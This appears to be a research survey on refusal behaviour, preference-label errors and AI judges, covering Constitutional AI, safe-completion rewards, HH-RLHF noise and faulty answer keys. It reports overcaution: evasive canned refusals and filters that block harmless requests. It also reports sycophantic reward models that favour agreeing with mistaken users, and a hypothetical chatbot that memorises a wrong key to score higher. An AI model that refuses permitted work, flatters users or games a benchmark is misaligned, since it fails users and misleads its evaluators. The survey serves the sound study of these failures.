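*Constitutional AI* changed how people compared finished models. If two replies were equally harmless, raters were to choose the more thoughtful and open one over the more evasive one. The scores were Elo ratings, which convert win rates into points, as in chess.

Under the new instruction, the older assistant's harmlessness rating fell during the later stages of its training, and its lead over a model trained only to be helpful was much smaller than in the first paper. The researchers suspected that raters were now marking it down for evasion. Scores from a model trained to predict people's harmfulness ratings support this explanation. On 64 prompts designed to provoke harm, they showed the assistant's replies becoming progressively less harmful during training. If those scores are accurate, the assistant's rating is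 very unlikely to have fallen because its replies became more harmful.

The comparison with the first paper is less clear, because the researchers had also changed the company that supplied the raters and improved the underlying models. A cleaner test would have given raters the same pairs of replies under both instructions. The new instruction applied only to these tests. The assistant's reward model still used labels from the earlier period, so it continued to reward what the new raters penalized.

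### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model, which worked from a short list of written principles, or "constitution". They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. The model answered, criticized its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it first recommended an app, then rewrote the reply to explain that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten replies.

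This new model then produced pairs of replies, and a language model picked the better reply in each pair according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the final policy.

Raters judged the resulting assistant more harmless than the older one. The researchers also report that it was "virtually never evasive", though they illustrate this with examples rather than measuring it. When asked for the best career path for a woman, the older assistant replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this". The new one recommended whatever career suits her interests and talents, and listed several fields.

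None of the 16 principles for choosing between replies mentions evasiveness. The improvement may come as much from the replies being compared as from the labels. Both replies in each pair came from a model trained on rewritten answers, which were rarely evasive, so the pairs would seldom have included a canned refusal.

Too much training made the assistant harsh, or led it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. In one sample, it answered a question that stereotyped Asians by suggesting therapy, much as the early policies had. The researchers included principles against preachy or accusatory replies, and thought these helped.

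### When declining is the right response

A refusal is better than an answer when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, so training labels shouldn't penalize every nonresponsive reply. Declining can also be right when a model doesn't know the answer. Bai, Jones and colleagues tested their reward models on two human-written replies about US presidential elections. One admitted ignorance and suggested Google. The other was fluent but wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward models strongly preferred the second reply, so they evidently hadn't learned to favor declining everywhere, though they should have favored it more in this case.

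A label therefore has to record whether the request deserved an answer as well as whether the reply gave one. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology research prompts, keeps 15 clearly dangerous prompts separate from its main set of 141. A well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the dangerous prompts. A model that refused everything would also meet that threshold, but its results on the main set would show that it refuses indiscriminately. A single refusal rate across both sets would not show which set the refusals came from.

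The reply itself can also be hard to classify. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals on a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a reply that shuts down even safe related requests. Its second step groups hedging that omits key details, which could be evasive, with refusals that offer a useful, safe alternative, which could be exactly what the user needs.

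That method also trains the policy with a reward for not refusing harmless prompts, averaged with a general reward model's score. The refusal judge looks for direct refusals with phrases like "I'm sorry, I can't do that". A vague reply without such a phrase could avoid a penalty unless the general reward model gave it a low score. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a classifier with a separate label for indirect refusals, which should catch more of these vague replies.

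### Rewarding a safe answer over a refusal

OpenAI changed the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method used to train GPT-5 that gives credit for as much help as the safety rules allow. One reward model scores a reply's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is

r = h × s

A reply can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering relevant alternatives. Here is how the formula works with some invented scores for replies to a dangerous request.

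| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canned refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Explained refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Most of the details, a mild violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two scores instead would give the full instructions 1.0 and the canned refusal 1.1, so training would do little to steer the policy away from the instructions. Multiplying them prevents helpfulness from making up for a complete lack of safety, and also gives the canned refusal a low reward.

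OpenAI's earlier method rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, which made the model sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues sent o3, which was trained that way, two differently worded requests for the same information about igniting firework material from a distance. It answered one with full technical details and the other with a one-line refusal. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for the first request, but recommended the manufacturer's data sheets and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. This reply doesn't answer the question, because a licensed professional would still lack the numbers. However, GPT-5 openly said what it was withholding and where to look.

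To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one with each approach, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new approach made replies safer when a request could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety on other requests stayed about the same, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a plain refusal the lowest score.

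Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they didn't see OpenAI's safety rules. They compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

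The researchers kept plain refusals for some cases. If a user says they intend to blow up a building, the model should politely decline to give even general information that it could give someone else. *ALTSTEER* (2026) likewise does not change which requests are unacceptable, but tries to make the replies to them more explanatory.

### Needless refusal in recent models

Recent models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on several test sets of this kind and found the classic ones "close to saturated", so they no longer distinguish well between models.

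Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports low rates on the company's own tests, which cover 16 subject areas and seven languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models handled without helping to cause harm, and the share of harmless requests that they refused. The Claude app was tested with its standing instructions, and the other figures are for the model alone.

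| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: model alone | Harmful requests handled safely: app | Harmless requests refused: model alone | Harmless requests refused: app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

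The app's instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The conflict between being safe and answering harmless requests has shrunk to about one needless refusal in 65 requests at worst, but it hasn't disappeared. It is more visible in some areas, such as cybersecurity coding tasks, where Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

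Fable 5.1 scored lower on safety without the app's instructions, partly because partial answers can be graded as unsafe. In one test, it declined to give a drug dose for injection but gave specific details on making an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted many such replies as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Another grader might consider the same reply a good safe completion.

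These rates also leave out the effect of the separate filters that Anthropic applies to its public models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Fable 5, reports a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI. In Artificial Analysis's tests, about 8% of tasks went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Anthropic has since reduced the number of harmless requests that the filters block, but Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding work than Opus 5.

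## Mistaken choices in public preference datasets

Anthropic released the comparisons that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected for their assistant as a public dataset called HH-RLHF. It has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs, and researchers have trained many reward models on it. Several groups have estimated how many of its labels are wrong. Their estimates range from 18% to over 40%, and they differ mostly because the groups counted different things.

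Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, had people check the chosen answers to mathematical questions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used the program Cleanlab to look for doubtful labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports how often a reward model trained on the dataset contradicted the dataset's labels. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used AI judges to look for inverted labels, which mark the worse reply as chosen. For comparison, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a dataset of scores on a 100-point scale, for people who contradicted themselves.

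| Study | Data | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Góral and colleagues | 50 mathematical questions from HH-RLHF | Chosen answers that were inaccurate | over 40% |
| Pan and colleagues | 321,600 items from HH-RLHF | Labels that the program flagged | 39% |
| *RLTHF* | HH-RLHF | Labels that the reward model contradicted | 25% |
| Song and colleagues | Random cases from HH-RLHF's test set | Cases in which an AI judge found a fault | 18.4% |
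| Ghafouri and colleagues | PRISM | Similar items that one person scored at least 15 points apart | 19.9% overall, 56.4% for the median person |

### Wrong answers and wrong labels

Góral and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out the mathematical questions, then sampled 50 for three annotators to check. Because the sample is so small, the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. The sample is also weak evidence about other subjects.

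One of their examples is a request for the square root of 9. The chosen reply gives 3.16 and the rejected one gives 3, so the label is wrong. Another is a request to solve 23z + 3 = 10, where z is about 0.30. The chosen reply gives 0.7 and the rejected one gives 2.6. Both are wrong, but 0.7 is closer, so whoever picked it arguably made no mistake.

The models that wrote these replies were bad at arithmetic, so people must often have had to choose between two wrong answers. If each reply were wrong 63% of the time, independently of the other, both would be wrong in about 40% of pairs. A rate close to the one Góral and colleagues found could then arise even if nobody picked the worse reply.

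A model trained to imitate the chosen answers learns a wrong answer in both cases. A reward model learns only which reply is better, so training it to prefer 0.7 to 2.6 does little harm, but training it to prefer 3.16 to 3 pushes it towards a wrong answer.

### Labels that look doubtful

Cleanlab flags an item when a classifier's prediction confidently contradicts the recorded label. Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flagged items, so their 39% is the share of items with suspected label errors. The 321,600 items are exactly twice the number of training pairs, so the classifier seems to have seen one reply at a time, labeled good if people had chosen it and bad if they had rejected it.

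A good reply can lose to a better one, so a classifier that sees only one reply is a poor test of a comparison. Suppose reply quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people always choose the better of two replies. A reply of quality 0.7 beats 70% of other replies, so the classifier should predict that people chose it, and this prediction will contradict the label 30% of the time. Averaged over all replies, the classifier contradicts 25% of the labels, even though none of them is wrong. Cleanlab has its own rule for flagging labels, so we can't subtract this 25% from the 39%, but much of the 39% could have the same cause.

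The rates for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of items in three datasets that grade each reply separately, and 47.8% in SHP, which records Reddit users' preferences between replies.

The 25% in *RLTHF* comes from a reward model that scored both replies. That figure includes pairs with no clear winner and leaves out any mistakes that the reward model had learned to repeat. The same method contradicted 20% of the labels in OpenAI's Reddit summary data.

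Song and colleagues came closest to counting mistaken choices. They paired comparisons with similar ones from the dataset and had an AI judge decide whether either label was inverted. Because a case can contain two comparisons, the share of individual labels at fault may be below 18.4%. The judges are also fallible, since three from different model families agreed on only 48% of the cases. Overall, it seems plausible that a careful rater would reverse 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF's labels, with higher rates on some subjects.

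### People who contradict themselves

The PRISM figures measure whether people are consistent, not whether they are right. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same person had encountered, and counted a conflict if the person's scores differed by at least 15 points. They report that the median annotator had conflicts on 56.4% of such pairs, but also that only 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) conflicted overall. In an appendix, they report conflicts in 55% of a larger pool of 43,933 pairs, so the median probably comes from that pool.

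Many of these 136 conflicts may not be contradictions. All but one had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the person was scoring a different reply and may have been right to score it differently. The strictest test, which also required the replies to come from the same model, left 44 conflicts.

Those 44 are harder to defend. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this conflict and 24 others as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers given by people who have no real opinion. They attributed 14 more to opinions formed on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. They acknowledge that this classification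 depended on their own interpretation.

Inconsistent raters sometimes gave high marks to replies that did not answer the prompt. One user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, got advice on planning a cookbook, and scored it 100 one time and 50 another. Another got their own sentence back word for word and scored it 91 and 50.

Two people can disagree about which answer is better without either making a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, distinguishes mistakes from what it calls preference ambiguity. One user may want a detailed answer that another finds too long, and both labels are then correct.

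### Choosing between two failures

In another pair that Góral and colleagues print, a user asks for 27 + 10. The assistant replies that it has no idea because it is a smartphone, and the user becomes abusive. The chosen conversation ends with "Thanks for that input" and the rejected one with "I can only process feedback", and neither gives the answer, 37.

When both replies are bad, a rater who must choose one gives a label with almost no information about how to answer the question. A reward model also can't learn from the pair that both replies are bad, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between their scores.

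When Meta collected preference data for its Llama 3 models, annotators could write their own answer if they found both replies unsatisfactory, as Góral and colleagues note. If an annotator typed "37", a developer could mark that reply as better than either of the originals, and a reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to favor the answer.

People don't always notice that they need this option. In a separate experiment, Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 30 sums, each with two suggested answers and a free-text box. Both suggestions were wrong for three of the sums, and 14 people caught none of the three. These figures are rough, because the reported average of 2.02 caught per person is too high to fit the paper's other counts.

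In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators mark a pair "Neither response is valid". Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers discarded the pair if any of them chose that option. This keeps arbitrary choices out of the data, but a reward model learns nothing from the questions that neither model answered validly.

Agreement in the finished dataset was high (weighted kappa of 0.89), in part because Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They describe HH-RLHF as low-quality, partly because it relied on weaker models and on crowdworkers with limited quality control.

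### What random mistakes do

The simplest model of labeling errors assumes that a mistake reverses each label with the same probability, e. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer reply a to reply b. A label favors a if the person prefers a and makes no mistake, or prefers b and makes one:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The formula gives the following results for a reply that 90% of people truly prefer. The reward gap is log(observed / (1 − observed)), as it was for the Reddit summaries.

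| Flip rate e | Observed preference | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

If a fraction e of preference labels is flipped at random, the gap between the preferred reply's share of the labels and 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e on average. When e is below 50%, the preferred reply still gets more labels on average, but by a smaller margin. At a flip rate of 25% the margin halves, so it takes about four times as many labels to be equally sure which reply people prefer.

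The formula also shows why disagreement is poor evidence of error. If 70% of labels favor a reply, it could be that 90% of people prefer it and a quarter of the labels are mistakes, or that 70% prefer it and none of the labels are mistakes. Collecting more votes won't distinguish these cases, but asking the same people again might, because someone with a settled preference should give the same answer.

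If a developer knows e, they can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that uses

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the recorded label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. When half the labels are wrong (e = 50%), they contain no information and the denominator is zero. According to the guide, most real noise rates are between 5% and 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of e, which is very uncertain for HH-RLHF.

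### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how much label noise reward models tolerate by reversing 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF and three other datasets. Reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters trained on this data kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure was for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF. The other three models kept 89% to 93% on that dataset.

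These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70% and it keeps 90% of that, it is right 63% of the time and has lost about a third of its lead over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it is right only 55% of the time.

As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the models also became less confident, and the probability they gave to the chosen reply moved towards 50%, as the formula predicts. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the models had been overconfident to begin with, so this narrowed the gap between their confidence and their accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

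Confidence collapsed faster on HH-RLHF than on most of the other datasets, and Shen and colleagues inferred that its labels were noisier from the start. Noisier labels could have this effect. If 20% of labels are already wrong, reversing a random 30% of all labels leaves 38% wrong, and the distance from an even split shrinks to 24% (0.6 × 0.4) of what it would be if every label were right. But HH-RLHF also has more pairs of very similar replies, which would lower a model's confidence even if every label were right.

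Correct labels can also outweigh mistakes that people really made. When Song and colleagues trained a model on HH-RLHF with DPO, its preference matched the label on 71% of clean pairs but on only 41% of the pairs that the AI judge had confirmed as contradictory. On most of the contradictory pairs, the model had learned to prefer the reply that the faulty label rejected.

### Mistakes that lean one way

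Researchers still test their methods by flipping labels uniformly at random, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does. People's mistakes are more likely to depend on the question and the reply. *CleanRM* (2026) therefore gives each reply its own error rates, one for marking a good reply bad and one for marking a bad reply good. Where the error rate is high, the wrong labels dominate training and the reward model memorizes them.

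If people make mistakes 60% of the time on one question in ten and 5% of the time on the rest, the error rate for the whole dataset is only 10.5%. The reward model still learns the wrong order for that tenth of the questions (last row of the flip table).

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such patterns in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. One of the best predictors was whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. Being more truthful also raised a reply's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed that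 chance by more than about six percentage points, so the tilt towards agreement was mild on average.

The preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was mistaken. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. They tested these on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, an assistant from 2023. The reward model scored the reply that agreed with the user above the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions, perhaps partly because the short corrections gave no reasons. It usually scored the explained correction above the reply that agreed, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the reply that agreed higher 45% of the time.

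Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they had no views of their own to defend because they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. They found some of the falsehoods convincing. The researchers had made this likely by generating 4,096 attempts at each agreeable reply and keeping the one that another reward model scored highest. This selection makes the experiment a severe test, but training also pushes a policy toward replies that its reward model scores highly.

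Collecting more labels reduces random error, but it makes a mistake that most raters share more likely to win the vote. If 60% of raters prefer a falsehood, a majority vote of five raters picks it 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 picks it 85% of the time. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that bigger models may resist noise better, but that systematic conflicts between annotators would remain.

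Later audits found similar leanings in other data. Song and colleagues examined HelpSteer2, in which people graded single replies from 0 to 4. An AI judge checked 70 suspicious pairs of similar replies and confirmed that in 18 of them, the reply with top marks shared a flaw with the one that scored badly. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates. Song and colleagues suggest that raters favor fluent, well-formatted falsehoods, though they did not test this directly.

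Ghafouri and colleagues found a different bias in PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators scored how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the annotators scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who removes inconsistent annotators to reduce random error may therefore also make the reward model stricter, and the remaining annotators aren't necessarily right just because they are consistent.

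## AI judges given a faulty answer key

MT-Bench tests chatbots with two-part questions, usually graded by an AI judge. For mathematics and reasoning questions, the judge also gets a reference answer. GPT-4 wrote these references, but a judge uses them in the same way as human ones. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues checked all 40 references and found 15 (37.5%) faulty. Some gave a wrong final answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

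One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference uses the standard formula:

area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

The three terms are 0, −3 and −3, so the area is 3. GPT-4 wrote the second term as +3, got an area of 0, and concluded that the three points lie on one line. A judge that followed this reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

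### What a correct reference adds

Krumdick and colleagues corrected the faulty references and added 160 finance questions, with answers that financial analysts wrote and checked. Each question and answer took about an hour to prepare. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The graders counted a response as incorrect if any step was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

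Five of the models then judged each response with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa. The figures come from the paper's 2026 revision.

| Questions | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Those GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
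| Those GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The first row is not an average of the other two, because the level of agreement expected by chance differs between the groups.

GPT-4o judged little better than chance on the questions it had failed when it had no human reference. Its own answer did not help because it was wrong. The other four judges showed the same pattern on the questions they had failed, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.18 without a reference and 0.56 to 0.69 with a human one. A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached an overall kappa of 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them.

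In a second test, judges had to pick the correct response from a pair. Every judge with a human reference did better than the five reward models tested, the best of which had a kappa of 0.44. ROUGE scored only 0.26, even with the human references.

Some of the drop in agreement without a reference could also come from leniency rather than missing knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges and found that all of them were too lenient. On average, the share of answers each judge accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. If a judge can't answer a question, other models have probably failed it too, so a lenient judge makes more mistakes on those questions.

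Leniency can't explain the results for pairs, however, because each pair contained exactly one correct response. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on pairs for questions it could answer and 0.30 on pairs for questions it couldn't. When it was given its own answer as the reference, its kappa on the questions it couldn't answer fell to 0.16.

Lin and colleagues recommend giving judges their own answers as references. They found that a judge's skill at answering questions is then a much better predictor of its skill at grading. This makes it easier to choose a judge, but when the judge's own answer is wrong, it grades other answers against that mistake.

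A weakness of Krumdick and colleagues' study is that the human graders saw the same references as the judges and were told to grade as if the reference were correct, even if they found an error in it. Some of the agreement between people and judges may therefore come from both following the same document. The references had been through several checks, so the main result probably holds, but the true benefit may be smaller than the table shows.

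Even checked references can contain small errors. One question about a loan values the property securing it at $550,750,000, but the reference answer uses $550,744,248.99. The final ratio is 34.53% with either figure.

Despite these limits, the study is the strongest evidence in the cases so far for keeping good human references. Their correctness matters most. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had confirmed, and the margins of error overlap. A developer can therefore save effort by having experts check a model's answers, but where the model is wrong, someone still has to supply the right answer. Newer models would fail fewer of these questions, though they may need references just as much for those they fail.

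### Wrong references and unrelated ones

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges two kinds of bad reference, wrong and unrelated. To make the wrong ones, people edited the human references, changing the final answer but keeping the style. The unrelated ones were correct answers to other questions. With both kinds, the researchers told the judge in the prompt that the reference "is always correct".

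| Reference | Kappa, all five judges |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's, confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Unrelated | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

Giving judges a wrong reference was much worse than giving them no reference. It mainly caused them to mark correct responses wrong. They rarely marked incorrect responses right, since an incorrect response would usually have had to contain the same mistake as the reference to pass. An unrelated reference made little difference, presumably because the judges recognized it as irrelevant and relied on what they had learned in training.

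Judges sometimes passed responses that contradicted a wrong reference. Most of these cases were plain errors, such as a judge claiming that the response and the reference agreed. But in several cases GPT-4o, and no other judge, rejected the reference itself. In one, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o listed the reference's errors and marked the response correct, even though it had been told that the reference was always right.

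### When the judge knows better

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI judges override an answer key that contradicts their stored knowledge. The researchers took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one. They then wrote two sentence-length responses to each question, one matching the original answer and one matching the false one. Pairing each response with each answer key gave four combinations per question.

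One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The correct answer, Shere Khan, was replaced in the answer key with Bing Russell, an actor.

| Answer key | Response | Verdict that follows the key |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The researchers scored 13 judges on how often their verdicts followed the key. A judge could therefore score high even when its verdicts were false.

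Random swaps, like the one above, used a false answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. On SciQ, a set of science questions, these swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy in following the key from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less with these, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

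GPT-4o's verdicts were far from random, even though its score of 49.8% is about what coin-flipping would give. The breakdown by pairing shows the share of responses each judge marked correct when the key was wrong.

| Judge | Random swap: true response | Random swap: response matching the key | Plausible swap: true response | Plausible swap: response matching the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.6% | 99.8% |
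| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 25.4% | 94.4% | 5.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.8% | 32.1% | 11.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.9% | 30.3% | 36.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 59.2% | 97.3% |

In each pair of columns, a judge that always followed the answer key would score 0% and 100%, and one that always went by the truth would score 100% and 0%. GPT-5 came close to always following the key, but no judge consistently went by the truth. With random swaps, GPT-4o rejected nearly all responses, the false ones because they were false and the true ones because they contradicted the key. Qwen 2.5 72B often accepted both the true and the false response.

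Real mistakes in answer keys are usually believable, so the plausible swaps are probably the better guide to how judges handle them. Judges are likely to follow real faulty keys even more often than they followed these swaps, because the researchers kept only plausible swaps that none of the 13 judges accepted as the right answer. With difficult questions, judges often miss that the key is wrong. This may be why the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study, which used hard questions and carefully disguised errors, mostly followed the wrong references.

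### Effects on a benchmark score

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers in a benchmark's key contain plausible errors, and the judge makes no mistakes on the other 900. One chatbot gives the true answer to every question, and another has memorized the key, errors included. The rates for plausible swaps would give them the following scores.

| Judge | Truthful chatbot | Chatbot that memorized the key |
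|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.9% | 99.7% |

The memorizer wins with all three judges, but its lead ranges from under 4 points to almost 10. The truthful chatbot's score for the same answers also varies by more than 5 points between judges.

A judge that always follows the answer key reproduces its errors consistently, which makes them easier for an auditor to find. A judge that sometimes overrides the key accepts some correct answers that the key would mark wrong, but it also makes the bad keys harder to spot. Always following the key is more dangerous when the judge supplies the reward in training, however, because the policy is rewarded for repeating the wrong answer.

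### Why judges override the key

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to conflict between the key and the judge's own answer. To test this, they took questions that a judge got wrong and used its wrong answers as the new key. The judge followed the new key almost as well as the original, so it was evidently able to do the task.

Other results fit this explanation. Judges were more likely to disregard the key when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They followed the key more often on questions about facts that change quickly, where their own knowledge is likely to be weaker.

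Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the key reduced the drop in accuracy on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before answering increased the drop to 66.2 points. For the question about Mowgli, it wrote that the key was wrong and that the right answer was Shere Khan, then marked the response that matched the key as incorrect. With plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the drop slightly, from 22.0 points to 17.8.

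Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of AI judges, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Size alone doesn't explain its success, since larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Training a model to reason may help more than asking it to do so in a prompt. The ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ's random swaps, while the reasoning version lost 13.8. A much smaller reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, still lost 40.0.

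Developers can also train a judge to use references. In an early example, *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers with and without a reference, then trained smaller models on its verdicts. GPT-4 scored most pairs differently when it had a reference. Models trained only without references did poorly when given one, and those trained only with references did poorly without one, so the researchers trained on a mix of both.

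Zhu and colleagues considered it an advantage that developers could change the trained judge's preferences by changing the reference, without further training. But a faulty reference can also change the judge's verdicts.

### Whether a judge should follow the key

Lee and colleagues assume, with good reason, that a judge should follow the key. The key may be newer than the judge's training data, and some datasets deliberately use counterfactual answers. For the kettle question, the key is the judge's only source for the deadline.

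Overriding the key makes sense only if the judge is more reliable than the key. Suppose the key is wrong with probability k and the judge's own belief is wrong with probability j, independently of each other. When exactly one of them is wrong,

P(the key is the wrong one) = k(1 − j) / [k(1 − j) + j(1 − k)]

If 5% of the keys are wrong and the judge is wrong 30% of the time, the key is wrong in only 11% of the cases where the two disagree. If 18% of the keys are wrong, as may be the case for Humanity's Last Exam, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the key is wrong in 66% of them. A judge that overrode the key would still be mistaken in the other third.

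It would be safer for the judge to record the conflict and let a person settle it. Krumdick and colleagues similarly asked their human graders to follow the reference but write down any error they found in it. Many AI judges have no way to do this. The main prompt in Lee and colleagues' study, which OpenAI wrote for its SimpleQA benchmark, requires the judge to return only a single letter.

### Keys that do not answer the question

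Given a good reference, a judge can give a low score to a nonresponsive answer that a metric would reward. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the question is how many albums a band would have made if it had added two more to its first two. The two answers are "4", which is correct, and the fragment "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The reference is a full sentence that begins with the same four words as the fragment, so ROUGE-L gives the fragment 0.30 and the correct answer zero. The trained judge gave the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1.

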